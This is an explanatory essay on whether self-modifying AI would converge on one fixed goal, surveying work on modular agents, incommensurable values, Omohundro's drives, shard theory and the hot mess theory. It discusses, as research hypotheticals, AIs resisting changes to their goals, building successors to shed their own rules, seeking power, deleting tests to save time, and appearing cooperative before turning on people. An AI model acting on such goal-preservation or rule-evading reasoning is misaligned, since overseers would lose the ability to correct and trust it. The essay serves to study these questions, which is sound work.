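*Modularity benefits reinforcement learning agents with competing homeostatic drives* (Dulberg, Dubey and colleagues, 2022) compared the two kinds of design in a simulation. An agent moved around a grid with four resources, each most plentiful in a different corner. It had four internal levels, comparable to blood sugar or hydration, which each started at 0.5 and had a target of 5. Staying near one resource raised one level while the others ran down.

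One version of the agent was a single neural network that learned from an overall score. The other had four networks, which all received the full input but each learned from the score for only one level. Each network estimated how good every move would be, and the agent added up the estimates and took the move with the highest total. Both versions had about 1.09 million adjustable parameters and learned over a single life of 30,000 steps.

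The single learner needed a long period of partly random movement to learn where things were, and it improved as Dulberg and colleagues extended that period up to 10,000 steps. The modular learner did at least as well as the best single learners with almost no random movement. They attribute this to each network exploring while another controls the agent. For example, when the hunger network moves the agent toward food, the thirst network learns what is there.

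The modular learner also reached its targets sooner. Halfway through, Dulberg and colleagues fixed one of the levels at 20, a situation neither learner had encountered. The modular learner kept the other three levels stable, while the single learner's were disturbed and didn't clearly recover.

The scoring formulas may explain part of that last result. If d is a level's distance from its target, each network in the modular version learned from reductions in d². The single learner learned from reductions in

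√(d₁⁴ + d₂⁴ + d₃⁴ + d₄⁴).

Suppose one level improves from 2 below its target to 1 below, and the others are on target. The modular learner and the single learner both gain 3 points. If another level is stuck at 20, which is 15 above its target, the modular learner still gains 3, but by this formula the single learner gains only about 0.03. A single learner using a plain sum of squares might have done much better. The exploration result is harder to dismiss, especially since Dulberg and colleagues had chosen a key setting, the weight given to future rewards, to suit the single learner.

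A fuller study, *Having multiple selves helps learning agents explore and adapt* (2023), found similar advantages in a range of environments and reported that modular agents still coped well as the number of conflicting needs grew. It suggests that the same principles may explain why people have often described themselves as having multiple selves.

Bisin and Iantchev (2010), in *Evolutionary Selection of Modular Decision Architectures*, find that separate modules may also be an advantage because they limit the damage from harmful mutations. In their modular design, two modules each recommend an action, and a third picks the recommendation closer to its own standard. In their unitary design, all three modules connect directly, so every harmful mutation affects behaviour. If one module has two harmful mutations, another has one and the third has none, all three mutations harm the unitary design,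 but at most two affect the modular one. In a stable environment, the modular population therefore grows faster in the long run.

When the environment fluctuates, the unitary design can respond more precisely but may use more energy, and the modular design does better only if it is precise enough. In such an environment, internal conflict also helps by making individuals behave differently from one another, so an unnoticed change in conditions is less likely to harm them all. These results depend heavily on the assumption that mutations spread their effects through one design and not the other. Still, they suggest why selection might keep modules separate even when it could merge them.

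### Values with no common measure

A person's ranking may be missing or unstable because of the options themselves, whereas all these explanations attribute the problem to the person. The philosopher Isaiah Berlin held that there are many genuine values, such as liberty and equality, which can conflict and which no single measure can rank. If he was right, a person who can't rank two options may be judging them correctly.

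Philosophers call such options incommensurable, though Chang (2013), in *Incommensurability (and Incomparability)*, notes that the word covers "a jumble of loosely related ideas". Here it means that neither option is better and the two aren't equally good. The main argument for such cases, the small-improvement argument, starts from an example by Joseph Raz, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* sets out. Suppose Ruth could have a successful career as a lawyer or as a clarinettist, and neither seems better. If the two were exactly equal, a slightly better legal career would be better than the musical one. But a small pay rise for lawyers doesn't seem to make the legal career better than the musical one. So the careers weren't equal, and since neither was better, they must be incommensurable.

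One reply is that Ruth doesn't know which career is better. Someone who can't tell which of two heavy boxes weighs more still won't be able to tell after adding a gram to one, even though one may well be heavier. Ignorance therefore produces the same pattern as incommensurability. The reply is less convincing when the person has all the relevant information. The philosopher Ruth Chang gives the example of someone tasting a cup of coffee and a cup of tea to decide which tastes better to her. She may find neither better and still not prefer a slightly more fragrant coffee to the tea, and it is hard to say what fact she is missing.

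Another reply is that "better" is vague. Some men are neither clearly bald nor clearly not bald, and counting their hairs wouldn't help. Similarly, it may be indeterminate whether law is better than music for Ruth. John Broome has argued that this kind of vagueness rules out incommensurability, but other philosophers have found many counterexamples to a principle his argument relies on. A more modest argument is that everyone already accepts that words are vague, so we may not need a further, more mysterious explanation.

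Chang thinks that incommensurable options can still be comparable. She says that Mozart and Michelangelo are "on a par" in creativity, a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal. Mozart is clearly more creative than a bad sculptor, so those two can be compared. Chang then considers a series of sculptors, each slightly better than the last, that runs from the bad sculptor to Michelangelo. She doubts that one small improvement could make comparison with Mozart impossible. This is the weakest point of her argument, because similar reasoning, that losing one hair cannot make someone bald, would show that nobody is bald.

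Feeling torn is poor evidence for any of these views. Ruth may clearly prefer burgers and still regret missing the fish, because the burgers don't replace what she gives up. It is better evidence if someone has no preference between two options even after reflecting on them, and still has none when one option is slightly improved. The experiments on whether people correct their choices are only weak evidence of how common this is.

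### More computation and the power to self-edit

Some sources of conflict among human goals wouldn't carry over to an artificial mind. Software has no imprinted genes, and a mind that could plan quickly and with little computation would have less use for habits. If it discounted hyperbolically, it could switch itself to a fixed discount rate and stop reversing its plans, though it might not do so at once. In Ainslie's example, someone who could edit her later choices but not tie today's choice to them would best serve her present values by taking the 100 now and making herself wait from next month onward.

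Extra computation wouldn't easily remove the advantages of separate parts. If an animal stores a response for every combination of its needs, each additional need with ten levels multiplies the number of entries by ten, so a thousand times the memory covers only three more needs. *selection processes for subagents* gives the example of a neural network that has to find the median of two equally large sets of numbers combined. If every number in one set is smaller than every number in the other, the median is halfway between the largest of the first set and the smallest of the second, which two separate parts can find. The more the sets overlap, the more comparisons the network has to make between them, and the less well the division works. Whether a larger mind has separate parts may therefore depend on the structure of its problems as well as on its size.

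An agent with separate parts can still have coherent preferences. Dulberg and colleagues' modular agent adds up its networks' estimates before every move, much as Ruth does when she scores her dinners. A mind could also use separate learners while it explored and merge them afterwards, though it might regret merging them if its environment changed.

More computation would help with incomparable values only if the problem is ignorance. If "better" is vague, a self-editing mind could adopt a sharper definition, but the old one would not determine where to draw the line. If two options really are incommensurable, the mind could still rank them, but it would be creating a new preference rather than discovering one it already had.

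## The case that self-improvement ends in one fixed goal

Internal conflict may serve an animal well, but an AI that can rewrite itself might still have good reason to get rid of it. Omohundro, the philosopher Nick Bostrom, and the AI safety researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares have each defended parts of an argument that repeated self-modification would leave an AI with one goal that no longer changes. In its strongest form, the argument has four premises:

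1. An agent with inconsistent preferences wastes resources, judged by what the agent itself wants.
2. A sufficiently capable agent notices the waste.
3. An agent that can edit itself can remove the inconsistency, and will do so if the repair costs less than the waste.
4. Once an agent's preferences are consistent, it protects them, because a successor with different preferences would do less to satisfy the present ones.

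If all four are true, self-modification keeps removing inconsistencies until the agent has a utility function it has no reason to change. "One goal" here means one utility function, which could have many parts, like Ruth's scores for her dinners.

### The argument step by step

Omohundro (2007), in *Transcript of Singularity Summit Talk*, imagines someone who keeps driving between three cities because his preferences among them form a cycle. Von Neumann and his successors had started from axioms of rational choice. Omohundro thought it would be hard to show that an AI with a complicated history must obey any particular list of axioms, so he argued instead that an agent that breaks them loses space, time, matter or energy, which it needs for almost any goal.

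An agent can lose in this way even if nobody exploits it. In *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017), Yudkowsky discusses a hospital administrator who cares only about how many lives he saves. Suppose he pays $1 million for a liver transplant that saves one life, but turns down a $100,000 dialysis machine that would save three. If he had bought the machine instead, he would have saved two more lives and had $900,000 left. Once he can no longer gain lives by moving money around, his choices imply a roughly consistent price for a life, even if he would never name one. (Philosophers dispute whether an agent needs a full utility function to avoid such losses.)

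The agent can notice the problem without knowing any decision theory. In Arbital's *Sufficiently optimized agents appear coherent*, Yudkowsky describes an agent that pays $50 for each of three taxi rides and ends up where it began. He thinks even an agent with a jumble of shifting drives could recognise that it had wasted $150 and try to act differently. If the AI misses the problem, its programmers may fix it, since they don't want to waste money either.

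In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), Omohundro says that a self-improving AI would look for every flaw in its own design, including those that no rival has exploited yet, and remove them "if it is not too expensive". It would also write out its goals clearly, even if its programmers had left them implicit in a complicated algorithm, because it would expect its later versions to modify themselves too, and they would need to know its present goals to serve them. Omohundro doubts that programmers could prevent this by giving the AI an aversion to changing its own code, because it might build another program to do the forbidden computations. *The basic AI drives* (2008) calls such tendencies "drives", meaning that they will be present unless something explicitly counteracts them.

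The last step is goal preservation, an agent's tendency to keep its final goals from being changed. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, calls it "goal-content integrity". An agent is more likely to achieve its present final goals if its future self still has them, so it has a reason to prevent changes to them. Its instrumental goals can still change as it learns. *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), from Omohundro's company Self-Aware Systems, gives the example of a robot that wants only to win as many chess games as possible. The robot would resist attempts to make it value checkers too, because any time it spent on checkers would be taken away from chess.

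Omohundro and Bostrom both allow for exceptions to goal preservation. An agent might delete a part of its utility function that takes up a lot of storage and will probably never affect a decision. It might deter attacks by visibly adopting a desire for revenge, even when taking revenge would harm it. It might also have a final goal about its own goals, such as becoming compassionate. Omohundro calls these "odd cases", though the revenge case may not be so odd in a world with several powerful AIs. In formal models, goal preservation also depends on whether the agent judges its future by its present utility function.

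Bostrom's paper supports goal preservation much more than it supports the rest of the argument. He points out that an agent with inconsistent probabilities can lose money to a clever bookmaker, but he thinks this gives it no strong general reason to remove every inconsistency. If the agent doesn't expect to meet such a bookmaker, or has a policy of not betting, it loses little by keeping them. He is writing about beliefs, but the same seems true of inconsistent preferences that rarely affect a choice.

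### Why humans may not be a counterexample

Humans are the most obvious problem for this argument, because they are intelligent and have stayed inconsistent. One reply is that people can't rewrite their drives. Someone who decides that she shouldn't crave sugar will still crave it. Most of the cycles that the Cornell students corrected had come back a few weeks later, as one would expect if people can correct an answer but not the process that produced it.

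Another reply is that natural selection removes flaws only in situations that arise, whereas a self-improving AI could look for flaws in situations it had never met. A male bird once mistook its reflection in the shiny bumper of Omohundro's car for a rival. It flew at the bumper for hours and came back every day for a month. Had the species evolved among shiny bumpers, birds that ignored them would have had more offspring. Natural selection can also leave in place an inconsistency that makes someone miserable if it doesn't affect how many children she has.

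These replies explain why human inconsistency is weak evidence about self-editing agents. But Omohundro overstates his case when he says that people behave irrationally only in situations that were rare during their evolution. Our ancestors must often have had to choose between a reward now and a better one later, and people still reverse such choices. Some conflict within the mind may also have survived because it was useful, as Livnat and Pippenger's work on optimal brains suggests.

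People also change their final goals willingly. Bostrom's example is someone who decides to have a child, expecting to love the child for its own sake, although she doesn't particularly like children now. He suggests that she may already want to become a person who cares like that, or want experiences that require it. If so, her deeper goal stays the same. But one can imagine a deeper goal behind almost any change of goals, so this explanation makes the argument harder to test.

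### From many learned drives to one goal

The argument applies even if programmers never give an AI a utility function. Suppose that training leaves an AI with a drive to finish tasks quickly and a drive to check its work, and that the wording of a request determines which one it follows. It sometimes writes long tests for its code and sometimes deletes them to save time. A settled rule, such as testing only the code that handles payments, might serve both aims better than switching between them.

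This example also shows why an agent that protects its goals might still let them change while they are unsettled. A compromise can satisfy each drive more than continued conflict would. Compromise works less well if one drive already prevails nearly every time, because it would then satisfy that drive less than the conflict does.

In *Jeremy Gillen's Shortform*, Gillen distinguishes a system that works toward the same goal in every context from one whose goals depend on the context. He broadly accepts that a very capable AI need only have goals that depend on context. But he calls this an "unstable state", with at least some pressure toward a fixed goal in both training and use.

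Some drives may be more likely than others to survive self-modification. Steven Byrnes, in *Foom and doom 2*, argues that an AI that wants more human lives will build a successor that wants them too. An AI that only objects to committing murder itself has no such reason to pass that objection on, because a murder by its successor would not be its own act. Repeated self-modification could therefore remove rules about the AI's own conduct and leave its goals about the world. An AI whose rule also covered its successors' actions would have a reason to preserve it, so the outcome depends heavily on exactly what the AI learns.

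Yudkowsky and Soares make a similar point about effort in *It's Hard to Get Robust Laziness*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. A lazy AI might avoid work most easily by building a tireless AI to do it. They also think that continuing to push the world in some direction is a simpler and more stable way for a mind to plan than pushing a little and then stopping. They consider this a recurring lesson of research on the problem, but it is a prediction about AIs that nobody has built yet.

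### Value systematisation

Richard Ngo's *Value systematization* (2023) describes a way values can become coherent that doesn't depend on waste. An agent systematises its values when it learns to represent them as examples of simpler, broader ones. Ngo compares this to how physicists came to see Newtonian mechanics as a special case of general relativity.

For example, someone might at first value honesty and many other things for their own sake. She then becomes a utilitarian and concludes that honesty is good only because it tends to increase welfare. She mostly behaves as before, but she now lies when she thinks a lie will do more good.

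An AI might similarly start with separate values such as curiosity, access to more tools and a stockpile of resources. If it comes to see all three as instances of gaining power over the world, it will have reason to seek kinds of power that none of them covered. More benignly, an AI that values human morality and coordination with other AIs might come to value benevolence toward all agents. Either change might happen only after training, when the AI meets a new kind of situation. Ngo compares this to a politician who thinks seriously about what to do with power only after winning an election.

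One commenter on Ngo's essay objects that an agent with three values has no reason to care about a fourth that sums them up, except as a shortcut for calculation. Ngo replies that the original values are often too vague to settle conflicts between them, or to answer questions such as what counts as lying, and that a capable mind will tend to correct parts of its thinking that don't make sense. This is plausible for values like honesty, but less so for precise ones, such as the commenter's example of wanting a particular gear to turn once a minute.

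Ngo doesn't expect the process to go all the way to one extremely simple goal. Agents also want to preserve the values they already have. He suspects early human-level AIs will do so more than people, because size and data limit artificial neural networks much less than human brains, so the AIs would have less need for simple values. Values can also become narrower. An AI that has learned to acquire resources might come to want only money, if money is the only resource in its later training. Ngo agrees that his account is very speculative, and it supports a trend toward fewer and broader values better than a single final goal.

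### Where an AI would settle

In *Reflection and Self-Modification Make It All Harder*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2025) argue against the hope that an AI clever enough to examine its own goals would correct them to match what its developers intended. The AI would use its current preferences to decide which preferences to have next. It would have a reason to fix its bad predictions about biology experiments, because good predictions help with almost any goal. But an AI that wants to bake cheesecakes 300 metres tall has no similar reason to stop wanting them, since wanting them leads to more giant cheesecakes.

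Even an AI that starts with some human-like drives might not keep them. Yudkowsky and Soares describe curiosity as a rough substitute for calculating how valuable a piece of information would be. People like their curiosity and wouldn't want to lose it. An AI that didn't feel this way might replace its curiosity with that calculation.

They also expect small accidents along the way to have large effects on where an AI ends up. Ruth's cycle gives a simple illustration. She prefers soup to burgers, burgers to fish, and fish to soup, and she can remove the cycle by reversing any one of these preferences:

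| Preference she reverses | Resulting order |
|---|---|
| Fish over soup | Soup, burgers, fish |
| Soup over burgers | Burgers, fish, soup |
| Burgers over fish | Fish, soup, burgers |

Each repair is equally small, and each puts a different dinner first. She has a reason to end the cycle, but that reason doesn't favour one repair over another. The case for convergence therefore gives much better grounds for predicting that an AI's goal will be stable than for predicting what the goal will be.

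A strange final goal would not necessarily make an AI dangerous. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, Joe Carlsmith is more optimistic than Yudkowsky and Soares that AIs with alien motivations might refuse to seek power over people, though he shares their alarm at having to rely on this.

### Coherence as a pressure

Grace (2021) defends a weaker claim in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*. She thinks inconsistency gives an agent, or whoever builds it, an incentive to change it, and that coherent agents can also have an advantage over incoherent ones. But nobody knows how strong this incentive is, and changing the agent has drawbacks too.

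Grace's example is an assistant program that agrees to a gym membership for its owner at $5 a week, upgrades to $7 for extra morning classes, and then accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. It ends up paying $6 for less than it could have had for $5. If the program wants its owner to have a good membership and more money, it has a reason to change, even though an observer could call its behaviour coherent by supposing that it simply likes agreeing to offers. Grace uses this to answer the objection that any behaviour maximises some utility function. The pressure to change depends on the preferences that produce the behaviour, not on those an observer could make up to fit it.

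She expects the repairs to be small. A creature that is indifferent to buying a red ball at any price between ten and fifteen blue balls is more likely to settle on a price of twelve than to develop an unrelated desire, such as riding a dolphin.

Grace takes human inconsistency as a sign that the pressure toward coherence has limits, since hundreds of thousands of years haven't made people coherent. But she adds that computers have quickly learned to do things that took biological and cultural evolution that long, so software might also reform itself much faster. She also leaves open whether an incoherent agent should, by its own standards, want to reform. This is a gap in the stronger argument, because an agent can regret losing money without preferring to give up any particular one of its other preferences.

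### What would count against the argument

A very capable agent would probably notice inconsistencies that leave it worse off. The argument depends more on the claims that it would keep repairing them until its preferences were fully consistent, and that it would then protect those preferences. *Let's talk about "Convergent Rationality"* suggests that self-improvement may have limits it can't cross, just as repeatedly adding 1 to a number never produces infinity. An AI could become more rational at every step and still never become fully coherent.

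The argument also assumes that the AI cares about outcomes. Soares, in *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies*, thinks that powerful AIs will at least behave as if they do, because people are trying to build AIs that can bring about very specific results, such as a written cure for cancer, over long periods. This is a good reason to expect an AI to persist within a task, but a weaker reason to expect it to keep the same goal from one task to the next.

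Yudkowsky doesn't expect perfect coherence, which would take too much computation. He predicts on Arbital that people won't be able to foresee any large inconsistency in a highly optimised agent, because any inconsistency simple enough for us to predict should be easy for the agent to fix. He says this prediction could fail if some inconsistencies do no harm, or if there is a better way to make decisions than expected utility. It could also fail if developers build a powerful AI by running fixed algorithms on a huge amount of hardware and preventing it from modifying itself. He therefore advises against safety plans that would fail catastrophically if an advanced AI turned out not to be coherent.

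If the argument is right, inconsistencies that waste resources should become rarer as AIs become more capable and freer to edit themselves. Their goals should depend less on wording and context, and they should resist changes to those goals more. The strongest evidence against the argument would be an AI that could find a wasteful inconsistency and easily remove it, but kept it through many rounds of self-modification. It would also count against the argument if an AI's final goals kept changing after its preferences had become consistent, unless one of Omohundro's or Bostrom's exceptions applied. An inconsistent chatbot that can't edit itself is much weaker evidence. Researchers would need to estimate in advance how hard an inconsistency would be to fix. Otherwise, a defender could always say that the surviving ones were too hard to fix.

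## The case that goals stay plural or keep changing

The argument that self-modification ends in one fixed goal could fail at several points. An AI might notice its inconsistencies but keep its drives separate because doing so serves those drives. It might add new abilities and projects faster than it could reconcile them. Or it might reach a single goal and later see a reason to replace it. Different writers defend these possibilities. Any one of them could be right even if the others are wrong, but none would by itself make such an AI safe.

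### Drives that depend on the situation

The AI researchers Quintin Pope and Alex Turner proposed shard theory to explain how learning produces values. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary from the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) in Berkeley, gives the example of someone who sees a friend smile. The smile activates her brain's reward system, which strengthens the thoughts that led to it, such as deciding to visit the friend or to tell a joke. Eventually, situations like these make her want to spend time with her friends. Pope and Turner call such an influence on decisions a "shard". A shard is active only in some situations, so she may hardly think of her friends while she does her accounts.

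AXRP (2023), a podcast on AI safety research, describes shard theory as focusing on what AI training has in common with human learning within a lifetime. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for some of its outputs and strengthens whatever computations led to the reward. Suppose developers reward a model for fixing code, being polite and refusing dangerous requests. On this view, the model may learn three separate drives, each active in its own kind of situation, without learning to want reward itself or anything else the three have in common.

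The forum post "Contra Strong Coherence" extends this idea to intelligent systems in general. It calls a system strongly coherent if its decisions are well described as maximising a single fixed utility function, and argues that strong coherence may be unnatural for intelligent systems. Its evidence includes the separate drives that evolution gave mammals, such as those for friendship and play. The author accepts that agents may learn to avoid dominated strategies, but expects their values to remain changeable. The author calls all this low-confidence speculation.

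Shard theory also suggests that an agent able to edit its drives would use its current drives to decide which edits to make. If it cares about its friends, it will tend to reject an edit that would lead it to neglect them, for the same reason that Omohundro's chess robot would refuse to start valuing checkers. Goal preservation would then protect each drive separately. *Shard Theory*, an overview on the Alignment Forum, suggests that sophisticated shards behave as if they were negotiating with one another. If so, self-modification would produce a settlement among an AI's drives that could last without becoming a single goal.

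Ruth's dinners illustrate this. When she let a majority of her three goals decide, her choices went in a cycle. Suppose she instead has a usual dinner and changes it only if the change is no worse for any of her goals. Both alternatives to soup cost more, both alternatives to burgers please her friend less, and both alternatives to fish are worse food. She keeps whichever dinner she started with, so her choices no longer cycle.

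No utility function can represent these choices. If her usual dinner is soup, she will turn down the fish even when the restaurant improves it slightly, because it still costs more. But if her usual dinner is the ordinary fish, she will turn down the soup. A utility function would need

u(soup) ≥ u(improved fish) > u(fish) ≥ u(soup),

which is impossible. Ruth has preferential gaps, and philosophers dispute whether an agent with such gaps must be open to exploitation. Her rule also protects itself. If soup is her usual dinner, a new rule that counted her friend's pleasure twice would give her burgers, which cost more and are worse food, so she would reject it.

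The settlement is less stable if she plans many dinners at once. She might accept an expensive dinner when her friend visits in return for much cheaper ones when she eats alone, and come out ahead on all three goals over the month. The more of these exchanges she makes at consistent rates, the more she resembles an agent with a utility function. An AI that plans far ahead would have many opportunities to make such exchanges. Its drives seem most likely to stay separate if it can't foresee the exchanges, or can't trust its later versions to keep to them.

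If shard theory is right, drives may also be less protected than the comparison with negotiation suggests. A drive can influence an edit only if it is active when the AI considers the edit. An AI that rewrites itself in the middle of a programming task might be strongly motivated to work fast and hardly motivated to be kind to users, so it could delete its kindness with little resistance. Which drives survive might depend on what the AI is doing when it edits itself.

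An agent could also leave its own drives alone and still build a successor with only one drive. Many people would refuse a pill that made them maximise a simple utility function, but some of them are trying to build highly capable AIs with minds quite unlike their own. Defenders of strong coherence need only one single-drive successor to work. But nobody currently knows how to specify a highly capable mind by hand. Developers find capable systems through training, which may keep producing a mixture of drives.

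Shard theory is easy to make untestable, because one can divide almost any behaviour into fragments and call each one a shard, just as one can describe almost any behaviour as maximising some utility function. *Broad Picture of Human Values* tries to reconcile shards with a single utility function that is stable across lifetimes and cultures and related to human flourishing. But "flourishing" is so broad that it could fit nearly any collection of human drives.

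A more useful version of shard theory predicts that a self-improving AI will keep acting on different values in different situations, and will avoid edits that sacrifice one active drive to another. It would be wrong if AIs with many learned drives regularly edited themselves to adopt one ranking that held in every situation, even when some active drives lost out. It would also be in doubt if researchers found that the apparently separate drives had all been means to one goal from the start.

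Having many drives wouldn't make an AI safe. Its drives might not include caring about people, and a drive to acquire resources could do a lot of damage even if it were only sometimes active.

### More intelligent and less unified

Sohl-Dickstein doubts that intelligence brings unity of purpose. His "hot mess theory of intelligence" holds that more intelligent agents tend to behave less coherently. Acting only in pursuit of one goal is a very strong constraint, and he expects it to be harder to satisfy in more complex systems. For example, a person can turn on the heating and leave the window open, but a thermostat can't make this mistake because it controls only the heating.

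He tested the theory with the survey described earlier. Fourteen scientists took part, most of whom had done research in both neuroscience and machine learning. Four of them listed machine learning models, non-human organisms, well-known people and human institutions. The five people who ranked these entries by intelligence were not among the six who ranked them by coherence, and Sohl-Dickstein didn't tell the volunteers his hypothesis. (One volunteer both wrote a list and ranked by intelligence.)

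When Sohl-Dickstein averaged the rankings, more intelligent entries tended to rank as less coherent among living creatures, among organisations and among machine learning models. Raters also judged the models, all known by early 2023, to be far less coherent than living creatures of similar intelligence. The trend was larger than the error bars, even though the coherence raters disagreed with one another. Sohl-Dickstein calls the survey a pilot and its results suggestive.

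The result for organisations may come partly from how people chose which ones to list. In the forum discussion *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment*, one commenter points out that an organisation probably has to be intelligent or coherent for anyone to think of it. Suppose half of organisations are intelligent, half are coherent, and the two traits are unrelated. If nobody lists organisations with neither trait, half of the intelligent ones on the list will be coherent, but all of the unintelligent ones will be. The list will show a negative relationship that doesn't exist among organisations in general.

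This doesn't explain the result for animals, but raters may have confused coherence with being easy to describe. The same commenter imagines an oak tree in a box with a lever that dispenses water. The tree won't pull the lever when it is dry, so it isn't pursuing water very effectively, but it may still seem more coherent than a rat because its behaviour is simpler. Sohl-Dickstein raises a similar possibility, that people see less coherence in intelligent creatures because they don't understand what those creatures are trying to do.

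The most important objection is that the raters judged unity of purpose, not the power to achieve results. A commenter on *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* would probably agree that Google is less coherent now than when it had fewer than ten employees, though it is far more capable. The intelligence ranking didn't measure that power either, because Sohl-Dickstein told its raters to ignore, as far as possible, how effectively each entity used its intelligence.

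He accepts that an agent could become less coherent but more effective. Its effective ability is roughly its total ability multiplied by the share it uses coherently. An agent that has 10 units of ability and uses 90% of them coherently has 9 units of effective ability, while one that has 100 units and uses only 40% coherently has 40.

The survey therefore does little to show that incoherent AIs would be harmless. In the same forum discussion, a commenter parodies Sohl-Dickstein's argument by having amoebas conclude that humans are too much of a mess to threaten them. People kill amoebas all the time with bleach and soap, often without noticing. *Notes on the hot mess theory of AI misalignment* suggests asking how much a system influences its environment, which seems a better way to judge danger.

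However, the Google example supports much of the hot mess theory. If Google became more capable by taking on projects that have little to do with one another, a self-improving AI might do the same. It could become very good at each of its projects without the projects ever serving a single final goal.

Sohl-Dickstein acknowledges that sufficiently intelligent entities might examine their own behaviour and make themselves more coherent, as people perhaps do when they found an organisation with a clear mission. Developers will also favour systems that use their intelligence effectively, because even a very intelligent model is hard to sell if it keeps undoing its own work.

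An agent has limited resources and may get more of what it wants by using them on its projects than by making its goals more coherent. The value of doing so depends partly on its aims. An agent with open-ended aims that it expects to pursue for a long time has more reason to work on coherence early, while one with many modest projects may never find time for it.

The hot mess theory predicts that as an AI improves itself, each more capable version will be harder to explain by any single goal. Sohl-Dickstein says he would worry if intelligence and coherence started to rise together. Testing the theory will require better measures than people's impressions. For organisations, he suggests estimating the share of money or staff time that goes to activities unconnected with the mission. For an AI, researchers could track how much of its own work it undoes. Hägele and colleagues later measured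 something narrower, how much models' errors varied across runs, and found no consistent relationship with model size.

Sohl-Dickstein thinks incoherence in AI would be obvious at every stage of development, whereas a coherent AI with the wrong goal might seem cooperative until it turned against people. He still expects incoherent AIs to cause harm, which he compares to industrial accidents and misinformation.

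### Revising a final goal

Even an AI that settled on one final goal might not keep it. In *Fully Autonomous AI*, the philosopher Totschnig (2020) challenges the "finality argument", his name for the argument that an AI would preserve its final goal. He thinks this argument wrongly separates what an agent wants from what it believes about the world.

An agent's beliefs affect what its goal means. Totschnig discusses the philosopher Steve Petersen's example of an AI whose goal is to make as many paper clips as possible. If the AI decides that the objects it makes would no longer be paper clips once it had used up all the paper and all the people who might clip it, it has a reason to stop well before that point.

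Defining the goal in technical terms may not help, because technical terms depend on scientific theories that can turn out to be wrong. Chemists once believed that burning materials released a substance called phlogiston. Suppose an AI built at that time had the goal of removing phlogiston from the air, and then learned modern chemistry. It could conclude that its goal was impossible, or work out what its builders would have wanted had they known about oxygen. The original goal doesn't settle which it should do.

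Totschnig notes that Bostrom accepts that an AI's view of the world might change this radically. Even if the goal kept its name, that would be little comfort to people who had relied on its old meaning. The possibility that a goal's meaning could change is the strongest part of Totschnig's case, though it probably applies to some goals much more than others. Physicists have revised their theories of space and time without changing what anyone means by a loaf of bread, but a goal such as serving humanity leaves far more room for reinterpretation.

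Totschnig also argues that an agent's beliefs affect whether it considers a goal worth pursuing. A general intelligence would understand that goals need some basis in values and would drop a goal that it found to have none. Philosophers disagree about whether values come from objective facts, from reason, from evolution or from an agent's own will. Totschnig expects that, whichever view is correct, the AI will change its original goal once it finds values in the relevant source.

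Totschnig compares this to a person who gives up a political cause to devote herself to her family. Defenders of the finality argument would say she never had a truly final goal, because evolution left her with a jumble of motives. Totschnig thinks people sometimes make such changes because they have come to a different view of what is valuable.

This step is much less secure. An AI could understand everything philosophers have written about values and go on making paper clips. People who learn that evolution explains their love for their children don't usually stop loving them. The Ethics Blog (2022) objects that Totschnig projects human self-images onto AI, and the objection has some force here. He needs a reason to think that understanding what makes a goal valid would lead any intelligent agent to care about it.

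Another objection is that an agent needs some standard to reassess a goal, and that this standard is its real final goal. Dennis (2020), in *Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making*, describes an AI that makes paper clips because its highest goal is to serve humanity. Once it judges that there are enough paper clips, it starts making something else. Its highest goal is still the same, even though it appears to have changed goals.

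The objection shows that every revision needs some standard, but not that the same standard guides every revision. Someone might first decide that loyalty doesn't require lying for a friend, because she values honesty. Years later, she might decide that honesty doesn't require revealing a friend's secrets, because she values loyalty. After enough changes like these, she may hold neither value in its original form, and no third value need have guided her throughout. An AI could perhaps work in the same way, although a designer could also give it a fixed hierarchy like Dennis's.

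Dennis herself doesn't accept that a rational agent will never change its goal, but her reasons are more practical. An agent can't predict the world perfectly, so it might change its utility function by accident. Many AI systems also don't search for the best possible action, and may instead save time by choosing one that is good enough. Such a system could sometimes change its utility function on purpose. Neither case requires the AI to have discovered anything about what is valuable.

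If Totschnig is right, an AI's final goal should be most likely to change when the AI learns something that undermines the ideas behind that goal. A change made purely for bargaining advantage wouldn't support him, since the AI would have judged that change by its old goal. The best evidence against him would be an AI that understood the world broadly, could explain what was wrong with its goal, and could easily change it, but kept it through several upheavals in its beliefs. Researchers would need to decide beforehand what counted as the same goal. Otherwise, each side could label any result a change or a reinterpretation to suit its own view.

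Totschnig concludes that people need not fear an AI that turns the universe into paper clips, but can't hope to control a human-level or superhuman AI either. Dennis is less pessimistic about control, because people might be able to fix the values an AI uses to choose its goals, if they could specify those values accurately. Totschnig's reassurance about paper clips also seems too strong. An AI might do enormous damage before it reconsidered its goal, and its next goal could be just as bad for people.

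## Does avoiding exploitation require a utility function?

Whether an AI's goals could stay plural depends partly on what it would lose by keeping them that way. The case for convergence rests on the assumptions that an agent without a utility function will eventually accept an avoidable loss, and that a capable agent will fix this by acquiring a utility function. This is fairly convincing for agents with circular preferences, but much less so for agents that lack a preference between some options, and most of the recent dispute is about the latter.

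### Preferences that go in a circle

Ruth's majority rule left her preferring soup to burgers, burgers to fish, and fish to soup. Suppose she holds a voucher for soup, and each preference is strong enough that she would pay $1 to act on it. A trader offers her three swaps:

| Swap | Voucher she now holds | Total paid |
|---|---|---|
| Soup for fish | Fish | $1 |
| Fish for burgers | Burgers | $2 |
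| Burgers for soup | Soup | $3 |

She ends up with the voucher she started with and $3 less, and the trader can begin again. Even free swaps would waste her time, as Arbital's *Coherence theorems* notes about a similar cycle.

Katja Grace doubts that this gives Ruth a reason to change. The three swaps cost Ruth $3, but by her own preferences each was an improvement worth more than the $1 she paid for it. Grace asks why Ruth should reform because of the $3 loss and ignore the improvements.

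Grace also thinks one inconsistency can spread. Suppose someone is indifferent between an apple and $1, and also between an apple and $2. If a loaf of bread is worth $2 to them, it is worth one apple and also two apples. Before long they are implicitly indifferent between almost everything, so they could justify becoming less coherent as easily as becoming more coherent. Grace admits that slightly incoherent people don't seem to see things this way, and seem to become more coherent with time. She would like to know why, because the explanation might not apply to AIs.

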